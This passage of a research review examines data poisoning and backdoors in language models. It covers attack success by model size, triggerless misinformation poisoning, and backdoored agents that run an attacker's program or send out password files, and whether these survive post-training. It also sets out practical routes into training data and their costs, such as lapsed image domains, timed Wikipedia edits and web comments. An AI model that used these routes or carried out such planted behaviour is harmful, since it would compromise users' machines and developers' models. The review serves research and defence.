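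The most recent comparison, *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent link between a model's size and the attack's success. The design of the attack mattered far more. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison was meant to make a model insert something the attacker chose, such as a particular country, whenever a user asked for a certain kind of writing, without needing a secret trigger. The attack worked 38.8 per cent of the time on average across 16 versions. The most effective version against each model worked more than 70 per cent of the time on 11 of the 12. The inserted item appeared in fewer than 1 in 200 answers to unrelated requests.

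Their results for each model family look more like the earlier findings than that summary suggests. Among the Qwen-2 models, average success rose from 30.1 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 52.2 per cent at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6 per cent at 32 billion. For Gemma-2 it decreased slightly, from 38.4 per cent at 2 billion to 35.8 per cent at 9 billion, the same direction Bowen and colleagues had reported. Two or four models per family are too few to establish a trend, but a model's family may well matter as much as its size.

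These findings don't fit perfectly with the idea that poisoning takes a constant number of documents. If larger models learn from fewer poisoned examples and clean data makes little difference, the number needed in pretraining should fall as models grow. Souly and colleagues found no decrease, but they compared only three document counts and could have missed a moderate one.

### Poisoning without a trigger

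Backdoors may be a special case. A rare trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing in the clean text contradicts the poisoned documents. When the poison consists of false medical claims, the clean text includes true claims that contradict them, so the balance between the two plausibly matters.

The best-known experiment on false claims is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, by Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*. They replaced one million of a training set's 100 billion tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation, equivalent to about 2,000 articles. The poisoned model produced 4.8 per cent more harmful medical content than a clean one, yet poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the tests that developers commonly use for medical models. The increase in harmful content is far smaller than the near-total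 effect of a successful backdoor, but the attack needs no trigger and could affect any patient who asks an ordinary question.

Alber and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles to do the same to a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. They increased both the data and the articles twentyfold, which assumes that the attack depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. If it depended on the number of poisoned articles instead, 2,000 would still be enough. Souly and colleagues did not test false beliefs, so we can't tell from their results which figure is right.

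General damage to a model is usually described by the share as well. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. They defined the damage Δ as the relative rise in perplexity and found that it roughly followed a power law in the poisoning rate ε:

Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

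C and a are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the poisoning rate multiplies the damage by 2^a, so if a were 1.5, the damage would rise by a factor of about 2.8. The researchers proved that a should equal 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, but their models gave fractional values instead. They suggest this is because much of the useful information in language comes from rare examples, and a model that can learn from those can also learn from poisoned ones. Both C and a changed during training and differed between model sizes.

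On this account, someone who wants to make a model worse at everything must corrupt a non-negligible fraction of its data, and a developer gains some protection by adding clean text. The experiments support this less strongly than the theory does, because Halder and colleagues compared poisoned and clean models trained on equal amounts of text. Within each comparison, the number of corrupted tokens rose along with their share, so no single comparison can separate the effects of the two.

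### Larger datasets and more harmful behaviour

Olmo 3's developers used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, more than 20 times as many as Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents of the same length would still be enough at that scale, where they would make up about 0.000007 per cent of the data. Developers also tend to train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and Souly and colleagues used as many as 40 only with their two smaller models.

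An outsider would also have to get the poisoned documents past crawlers and filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker would have to tamper with 100,000 to a million web pages for 250 poisoned documents to get through.

A more serious limit is that the behaviour in the main experiment, producing gibberish, was harmless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to secretly send out private data. A complicated behaviour might need more examples than a simple one.

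Some of the researchers behind the 250-document study, including Carlini and Javier Rando, have since tested this with other colleagues in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned data. They then gave each one ordinary, clean post-training to turn it into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine.

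The attack failed completely in all five runs that used 250 poisoned documents, but it often succeeded when 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token dataset was poisoned. When the trigger was something that a user's own request might contain, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert, the rate was 10.5 per cent. In a single attempt, the rates were 50.9 and 1.8 per cent. When the team expressed the same rule in a different style of document, at the same poisoning rate, the 92.7 per cent fell to 3.2 per cent.

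The failure with 250 documents is the clearest contrary result so far, but it doesn't show that Souly and colleagues were wrong, because the documents in the newer study were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, 250 documents came to roughly 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the earlier amount. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. In that run, the 4-billion-parameter agent misbehaved on 1.4 per cent of prompts that contained the rare string, even with 32 attempts at each. An attacker might find that rate useful against a service with millions of users, but the gibberish backdoor was far more reliable.

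One pair of runs also goes against the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent misbehaved on 20.8 per cent of prompts, while the 4-billion-parameter agent, which had two and a half times as much training data, did so on 0.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues ran each of these only once, and chance had a large effect on their results. Three 4-billion-parameter agents that differed only in their random starting points misbehaved on between 3.8 and 20 per cent of prompts. The gap could be partly due to chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that the pattern found with gibberish holds for a behaviour this complicated.

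The two studies also measured success at different points. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish at the end of pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues reported what remained after their agents had completed every later stage of training on clean data. A backdoor that 250 documents planted and post-training then erased would also have scored zero on Hu and colleagues' measure.

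## Training experiments on whether the effect lasts

After pretraining, a language model goes through several more stages of training before release, mostly on data its developer has chosen. A backdoor from pretraining endangers users only if it survives all of these stages.

Later training could well remove the effect of poisoning. Each update changes weights that many behaviours share, so a model tends to lose behaviours that training no longer reinforces. Post-training also works directly against some of an attacker's possible goals. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests also works against a backdoor that makes it comply with them, even if the developer doesn't know the backdoor exists.

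Training corrects a model only for mistakes on the training examples. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes no mistakes during clean training and can fade only as a side effect of other changes. Those changes are also fairly small. Compared with pretraining, the peak learning rate Hu and colleagues used to build their agents was 25 times lower in fine-tuning and 1,000 times lower in training on pairs of better and worse answers.

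In 2024 Evan Hubinger and others reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could survive safety training, though they had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning models after pretraining.

### Four behaviours in small chatbots

Later that year Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pretraining data itself. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, or 100 million tokens. They then turned each model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on clean conversations and training it on pairs of better and worse answers. They assumed that the attacker could not control this later training and did not know the model's design.

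The team tried four behaviours, each in its own set of models.

| Behaviour | Trigger needed? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Lasted, in up to 100 per cent of answers |
| Repeating the private text in its prompt | Yes | Lasted, and larger models leaked more than unpoisoned ones did under a hand-written attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Did not measurably last |
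| Favouring one product or a false fact | No | Lasted as a consistent bias |

Zhang and colleagues called an effect persistent if poisoned models showed any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model after post-training. The gibberish backdoor easily met this lenient standard, and poisoned models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

The evidence on products and facts is weaker. To test whether a model was biased toward one printer brand, for instance, the team wrote two opposite answers to a question and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. A model could assign a higher probability to the answer favoring the brand and still rarely recommend that brand in conversation. But in one sample, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot wrongly told a user that Texas was smaller than California, so at least some of the bias reached its written answers.

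The team could not tell why the harmful-request backdoor failed, because they had not measured its success before post-training. An automated classifier rated the poisoned chatbots no less safe than clean ones, which might mean that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. But the trigger still often made the chatbots incoherent, and the team suggested that their models were not capable enough to learn such a complicated pattern. If so, the result is weaker evidence that safety training removes backdoors, since there was never a working one to remove.

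The researchers tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01 per cent worked about as well as 0.1 per cent, and 0.001 per cent still had a clear effect after post-training. They also tried 0.0001 per cent but did not claim a clear effect. In a dataset of this size, 0.001 per cent is a million tokens and 0.0001 per cent is 100,000. The 250 documents in the October 2025 experiment came to about 420,000 tokens, which is between the two, so these results do not show whether that backdoor would have survived post-training.

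The chatbots were also weak for their time. They were pretrained for only about 5 per cent as long as the open models they copied, and the largest averaged 51 per cent across eight standard tests, compared with 63 per cent for the fully trained original. Longer pretraining might strengthen a backdoor by making the model better at learning patterns, or weaken it by adding more clean text.

### How fast clean training wears a backdoor down

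Souly and colleagues measured the effect of clean text more directly. They took the backdoor that made Pythia switch from English to German and planted it in three versions of the model, varying how densely they packed the poison into batches, until it worked almost every time. Then they trained each version on clean data for at least 1,700 more updates, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

The backdoor weakened slowly in all three versions, at different speeds. One version's backdoor weakened faster than another's at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. Souly and colleagues wrote that with three cases "we do not feel confident making any claims" about what makes a backdoor last. Their caution seems right, because the ranking of the three versions depends on when someone measures them.

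In another run, the researchers trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its original schedule, then finished the schedule with clean text. The attack's success rate fell more and more slowly, with each doubling of clean training lowering it by about the same amount.

Clean training could also help an attacker. Just after the poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. Clean training quickly removed this fault, well before it removed the backdoor. Accidental switches make a backdoor easier to discover, so a moderate amount of clean training could leave the backdoor weaker but harder to find.

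Fine-tuning results were more encouraging for developers. In one set of tests, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the poisoned examples first, then on harmless requests and answers. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the harmful-request backdoor hardly ever worked, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests, so the backdoor must have faded as a side effect of the further training. But in practice, an attacker's examples would probably be scattered through the data, and some would come near the end, with little clean training after them.

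The team also tried training against the behaviour itself, as a simple stand-in for safety training. They fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, without using the trigger. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced the rate to almost zero, whether or not the team had first taught the model to follow instructions.

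This exercise was easier than a real developer's task, because the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted. Developers routinely train models not to answer harmful requests, but they would have no reason to write training examples against an unexplained switch to German or a preference for one brand of heater. The results of Zhang and colleagues are roughly what this would predict, since the only behaviour that did not last was the one that safety training opposes.

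Souly and colleagues also state in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training, but this refers to the German backdoor in Pythia. They did not post-train the 72 models from their gibberish experiment, and gibberish was the most durable behaviour in the 2024 study.

### Agents that type commands

These experiments judged a model by the text it wrote. Hu and colleagues judged their agents by the commands they issued.

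All three model sizes used the Qwen3 design. In the main runs, the 0.1 per cent of poison came to roughly half a million short documents. After pretraining, the team fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a computer's command line, and then trained it on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, rewarding solutions that passed an automatic check.

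One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which might turn up in a user's own request. Another was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a message or a log file. The table shows the percentage of test prompts for which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

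| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After training on pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
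| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

The success rate rose during clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model does not yet know the format in which an agent receives requests, so the backdoor has no visible effect until the model learns that format during fine-tuning. The low figures after pretraining are therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much of the backdoor fine-tuning removed. The last two stages give stronger evidence that the backdoor lasts, because they changed the results very little.

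Results also varied between runs with the file-path trigger. The three finished agents with 1.7 billion parameters misbehaved on 24.4 to 83.5 per cent of prompts. The three largest agents varied less, from 87.9 to 96.7 per cent.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean model, and did about as well as the clean model on command-line tasks. On prompts without a trigger, the finished agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. The file-path backdoor worked equally well with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern.

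The large gap between the two triggers may exaggerate how much the trigger itself matters. The team tested the file path in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is normal. They tested the rare string in unrelated jobs, such as checking files or logs, and excluded requests to install anything. For the attack to work with the rare string, the agent therefore had to depart much further from its normal behaviour.

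Testing for a command shows the possible harm much more clearly than testing for gibberish. The attacker could change the program that the command downloads even after the agent's release, without tampering with the model again. It is also reasonable to count a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeds, because one malicious program may be enough to steal a user's files. That measure would overstate the harm from a chatbot that occasionally produces nonsense.

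Even so, the team did not carry out the full attack. They counted a success whenever the command appeared in the agent's reply, and they tested single replies, not long jobs with many steps. A second language model judged that, in a sample of the commands, 98.5 per cent of those produced by the file-path trigger and 93.7 per cent of those produced by the rare string would have worked. Any damage would also depend on what the user had allowed the agent to do.

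The researchers mention other limits. Their agents only had to reproduce one memorised command. The researchers do not know whether a subtler behaviour would last, such as adding a different security flaw to each program the agent edits. They also left out midtraining.

A second study from October 2026 includes the baseline measurement that Hu and colleagues lacked. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who unknowingly builds a programming agent on a model supplied by an attacker. This is model poisoning by a supplier, so the study cannot show what a stranger's web pages could do. The backdoor made the agent send out a file of passwords and keys. It worked in all 100 test cases before the developer's training began, so the team could measure how much of it each stage of training removed.

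Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect. After 3,000 updates, the success rate was 8 per cent in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent at 7 billion and 7 per cent at 30 billion. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not bring it to zero. Reinforcement learning then made almost no difference, leaving rates of 7, 20 and 8 per cent. When the team put the trigger near the start of a job, the rate in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. That rise could be chance, because there were only 100 test cases, and Zhan and colleagues say they have not established whether such increases are reproducible.

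Both agent studies therefore suggest that reinforcement learning on practical tasks does little to remove a backdoor. But the largest model seems to have learned little from this training, as the share of standard programming problems it solved fell slightly, from 5.3 to 4.7 per cent. Training that has so little effect on a model's skills may also be unlikely to remove a backdoor.

That backdoored model solved 6.7 per cent of the same problems before the developer had done anything to it, while the clean original solved 33.7 per cent. A developer who compared the two scores would have noticed something was wrong, although the smaller backdoored models showed no such drop.

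### Secrets that never appear in the data

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, found that models can learn secret responses to secret prompts even when neither appears in the training data. The team, from Meta and the École polytechnique in Paris, added other texts calculated to change the weights in much the same way as the prompts and responses would. A developer who searches the data for strange phrases or examples of the bad behaviour before training might therefore miss the backdoor.

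These texts made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. In experiments with different rates, the effect was still detectable at 0.001 per cent. The models did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

The researchers wanted to help the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it, and they measured success accordingly. They gave the model a secret prompt and counted a hit whenever the next token of the secret response was among its 20 most probable choices. For a model that had never seen the data, the chance of getting every token of the response right is:

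chance = (20 ÷ V)^n

Here V is the number of different tokens the model can choose from (49,136), and n is the length of the response. For five tokens, the chance is about 1 in 90 quadrillion, so a match is overwhelming evidence that the model was trained on the data.

A match is much weaker evidence of danger, because a token can be among the 20 most probable without the model ever producing it, and the secrets were random strings with no harmful meaning. The models were also small, with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the person planting the secret had to know the model's design and how it splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues tested the models straight after pretraining, so the results do not show whether such secrets would survive post-training.

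If such behaviours did survive, developers would have fewer ways to deal with them. A developer who cannot find a behaviour in the data cannot delete it before training, and would not know to write training examples to counter it afterwards.

### From open models to commercial ones

A simple backdoor planted during pretraining can survive ordinary post-training in open research models with up to 7 billion parameters if the poisoned data amounts to about a million tokens. With 100 million poisoned tokens, a harmful command can survive in a small agent. None of these teams has shown a backdoor from only 250 poisoned documents surviving realistic post-training.

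Commercial developers train differently, and some of the differences should make poisoning less likely to last. The post-training recipe for the Olmo 3 models has 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, about 15 times as many as Hu and colleagues used, although they went through theirs five times. Olmo 3 also had 100 billion tokens of midtraining, about 28 times the minimum amount of clean text that Souly and colleagues used to weaken their German backdoor. If the decline is logarithmic, even that much training might not remove a backdoor completely.

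Other differences could help an attacker. In the main runs by Hu and colleagues, larger models kept the backdoor more often, and the biggest commercial models are far larger than any of these. A more capable model might also learn the harmful-request backdoor that was apparently too complicated for Zhang and colleagues' chatbots. Researchers can't tell from small models which of these effects would outweigh the others.

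Outsiders can't learn whether the effect lasts from testing a commercial model either. Most companies keep the details of their training secret, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger will get the same answers whether a backdoor survived or was never there.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers test whether poisoning lasts by deliberately putting harmless backdoors into their large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and checking which ones still work after training. A company could publish the results without revealing the rest of its data.

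## Studies of whether outsiders can reach training data

In almost every training experiment, the researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves. An outsider would first have to get it there. The main objection from researchers in the field is that poisoning studies skip this step, or assume that attackers can change far more data than anyone outside a company could.

Cinà and colleagues criticised attacks that need control of the entire training set, citing as an example a 2019 method for making poisoned pictures look almost normal. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made a broader complaint in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, writing that researchers had, in hundreds of papers, assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied only what would happen next.

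Whether the objection is right depends on where a developer gets its data, so it could be right for a bank but wrong for a company that builds chatbots.

### Phones that train a model together

The most thorough version of the objection concerns federated learning, a way for many phones or organisations to train one model without handing over their data. A central server sends the current model to some participants. Each participant trains it briefly on its own data and returns the changes, and the server averages them into a new version. Google has used this method to improve word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard. An attacker who controls some participants can send back harmful changes.

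Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, asked how many participants an attacker could realistically control. Leading attack papers had assumed up to 25 per cent. Gboard had about a billion installations, so that would be 250 million phones. The researchers thought a realistic limit was 0.1 per cent for an attacker who poisons the data on the phones, and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning, in which the attacker breaks into the phones and directly alters the changes they send back.

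They argued, in part, that an attacker would have to buy devices at about $25 each or take over other people's, and then avoid detection throughout training. Anyone who could do that, they said, could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware than from making a keyboard slightly worse.

They then tested attacks, including stronger ones of their own, within these limits. When 0.1 per cent of participants had poisoned data, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent on small photographs and from 85.4 to 85.3 per cent on shopping records. On handwritten characters, the paper gives the loss as 2 percentage points in one place and about 5 in another. The losses were small because the server uses only a few participants in each round, so many rounds include no attacker. Model poisoning did more damage when the server simply averaged participants' changes, but capping the size of each change kept most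 losses below 1 percentage point, even with 1 per cent of participants compromised.

These results are good evidence against the alarming percentages in earlier papers, but they cover only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, which may need only a very small share of participants. They also assumed that the operator already blocks fake accounts, which might otherwise be an attacker's cheapest way to gain participants. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs systems of this kind.

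### Companies that train on their own records

Grosse and colleagues asked people who worked on AI systems in industry who could access their training data. In 2023, 271 people filled in the anonymous questionnaire, although 70 of them skipped some questions. Only 6.6 per cent, or about 18 people, said that third parties could access the training data, while 71.6 per cent said it was not accessible and the rest gave neither answer. Only 4.7 per cent said outsiders could access both the training data and the finished model's input, as a backdoor with a secret trigger requires. The question was about access, so the share who let outsiders change the data may be lower.

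The researchers had no direct measure of how much data an outsider could alter, so they used the share that came from public sources. They compared that share with the amounts assumed in attack papers, most of which were about images.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that assume the attacker alters this much | Backdoor papers that assume this | Practitioners who take this much from public sources |
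|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | – | – | 30.3% |

Two of the practitioner figures are upper limits because the questionnaire used different brackets from the papers, and 20.7 per cent of respondents did not answer. Companies tended to use either a lot of public data or none, so the range researchers had studied most, 10 to 30 per cent, was the least common in practice.

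The comparison favours the attack papers. A company might take 60 per cent of its data from thousands of websites, but no single attacker could change all of them. But the experiments with language models suggest that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough, in which case a company that takes 3 per cent of its data from the web is not necessarily safe.

Training data that outsiders cannot access may still include public material. Among the respondents whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1 per cent used nothing from public sources, but at least 42 per cent used some, and 17.4 per cent got more than half of their data from them. An outsider could not open these companies' files but might be able to change a public web page before a company copied it. Grosse and colleagues did not know what checks the companies made on such material.

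Of all respondents, 48.1 per cent said they fine-tuned models that someone else had built, and only 24.3 per cent said they used no outside models. A company that fine-tunes an outside model inherits whatever that model learned, however carefully the company guards its own data.

The survey's results apply more to ordinary business AI than to developers of large language models. About a third of respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and over half used data with only 10 to 1,000 measurements or other details per example. The researchers also excluded people whose only work with AI was using products such as ChatGPT. The sample was skewed towards Europe and North America. The answers were self-reported, so they would miss any access that respondents did not know about.

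Shejwalkar and colleagues ran experiments on a similar case, in which up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, jointly train a model on their own records. They found data poisoning "completely ineffective" at lowering accuracy, even when the server had no defences. They considered model poisoning unlikely because either an attacker would have to break into a professionally run system and stay there throughout training, or one of the organisations would have to break its contract.

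The objection largely holds for a company that trains its own model on records that only its staff create. An outsider would have to break in, and someone who can break into a bank could make more money in other ways than by poisoning its model. The main danger is therefore employees. Cinà and colleagues recommend that companies let only trusted people change or approve training data and log who changed what.

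But many companies' "own records" contain text that other people wrote, such as reviews, complaints and emails. The dishonest firm that teaches a spam filter to block its competitor does it by sending mail, without opening the filter's training files. The survey's figure for third parties does not show how common this is, because the questionnaire grouped clients with employees. A company that trains a model on what its customers send is therefore more exposed than the 6.6 per cent suggests, though still only to people who can send it enough material.

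### Image collections and Wikipedia

When developers train on data from the web, outsiders already control the sources and do not need the developer to give them access. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of this material a stranger with little money could change.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examines ten well-known collections of pictures, three of faces and seven of images with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright prevent many publishers from distributing the pictures themselves, so they publish a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the listed address. The developer may then download a picture the publisher never saw, even though the list hasn't changed.

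At July 2023 prices, controlling at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each collection cost no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, that share is about 40,000 images. With $1,000, a buyer could control at least 0.01 per cent of the largest collection and 0.61 per cent of one small collection of faces. Older collections were generally more exposed, but on the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, a buyer could already control 0.1 per cent of its images for less than $1,000, because its publishers had spent nearly a year gathering the addresses.

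The researchers tested whether poisoning less than 0.01 per cent of a dataset could affect a model. They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, and left the captions alone because an outsider could not change those. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60 per cent of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90 per cent of the time.

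The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these collections from the original addresses. They bought six lapsed addresses for each collection and counted the requests, without supplying any pictures. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. This is probably an underestimate, because they used strict rules for what counted as a download. They also searched two of the collections for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

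Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers usually train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit stays in a copy even if an editor later corrects the article. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of editing records to estimate that someone who timed edits well could get them into the copies of 6.5 per cent of English articles, a widely quoted figure. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent, and training sets for those languages often rely more on Wikipedia.

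The researchers calculated the 6.5 per cent figure without making any edits. It doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive users, which they acknowledged would probably stop anyone from reaching that share. The figure is still useful as an upper limit on what might get through, because an attacker might need only a few articles. But people who quote it as the amount an attacker "could alter" omit its most important condition, which is that it assumes those defences are absent.

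### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten collections before publishing the results. Six of the collections now come with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from each picture. If anyone changes the picture, the code no longer matches. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they had recorded. When a developer turns the option on, the tool rejects any replaced picture.

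Checking pictures against their original hash codes also rejects many harmless ones, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would therefore discard over 60 per cent of the pictures that were still available. Looser checks would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a picture to pass. Developers have an obvious reason to leave the option off, though the study gives no figures on how many use it. Three large web collections published after the study first appeared did not include hashes.

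For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back while editors review recent changes. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would let editors catch 90 per cent of bad edits, up from 50 per cent. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the study does not report that they adopted either suggestion.

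### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia provides a tiny part of the text used to train a modern language model. It makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in the Olmo 3 pool, while 97 per cent come from Common Crawl. Taking over lapsed picture addresses does not work as easily against Common Crawl, because it stores the text of each page and a later owner cannot change the stored copy. Outsiders would have to publish their text before the crawler arrived, without knowing which pages it would visit or which ones a developer would keep.

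*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that such text gets all the way through. It concentrates on comment sections, where strangers can add text to websites they do not own. The researchers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, call their method HalfLife. It splits the journey into three steps and multiplies their probabilities:

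chance of inclusion = chance that a page carries comments × chance that the comment survives text extraction × chance that the page survives filtering

The second and third probabilities apply only to material that passed the earlier steps. To measure the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl collection made in late 2025. They replaced comments in the stored pages with short test passages, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through the same kind of text extraction and filters that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3.

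| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes checks for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes a quality test | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps together let through 5.5 per cent of the pages with planted comments that reached them. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2 per cent, but the researchers did not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase survival. Both results suggest that the filters' decisions depended mostly on the rest of the page. A filter that scores whole documents can easily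 keep a good article with one false comment underneath it.

Using the same method, the researchers found that advertising is a poor way to get text into training data. They checked more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only after a visitor's browser opens the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, the text they could extract still included nothing an advertiser had written. This makes the result for comments more persuasive, because it shows that the method does not give a positive result for every route.

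The researchers correctly point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes, but to reach that share someone would have to comment on every page in the crawl that carries comments, which nobody could do unnoticed. Their estimate that getting 250 poisoned documents through would take 100,000 to a million pages is more relevant, though it has some flaws that could make it too high and others that could make it too low.

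The figure may be too high because most of those pages have no comment section. An attacker would skip them and post far fewer comments than there are pages.

The estimate may also be much too low. Its first step counts all pages that display comments, including those that hold new comments for approval or block automated posting. In the study's breakdown of comment systems, fewer than a quarter of the pages let people post without an account. The test passages were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the well-known 250-document experiment. Matching that amount of text would take about 8,400 surviving comments, and nobody has tested whether a backdoor split into such small pieces would work.

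Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, and the study tested how well several kinds of poison survive this. Only 1.2 per cent of passages meant to teach a gibberish backdoor survived, and a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7 per cent of documents. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting could therefore work well against secret triggers but poorly against propaganda, because a program that preserves the meaning of a text also preserves its false claims.

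A finished model may not repeat a claim planted in its training data. The researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company in a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model gave the favoured answer a higher probability. With 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned, the largest model did so 71.5 per cent of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. Small models kept more of the bias than large ones. The lasting effect was weaker than Zhang and colleagues reported for similar claims, and it gives some reason to doubt that a modest campaign of comments would noticeably slant a finished chatbot.

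### The objection and the open web

For a developer that trains on the open web, the objection still holds against any experiment in which the attacker controls 10 per cent of the data, because no outsider could write a tenth of Common Crawl. But strangers do get some text into training sets every day. The question is whether an attacker can get in enough text, in a form that survives. Experiments on small numbers of documents have made "enough" look much smaller than it did when critics first raised the objection.

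The available figures do not show that such an attack would be easy. Carlini and colleagues came closest to guaranteeing that chosen material would reach a developer, but they did so for lists of pictures, and publishers have since given developers a way to protect several of those lists. For ordinary text, the HalfLife result is a probability calculated from one developer's published process. Commercial developers may crawl different sites and apply stricter or looser filters, and they rarely disclose enough for anyone to repeat the calculation.

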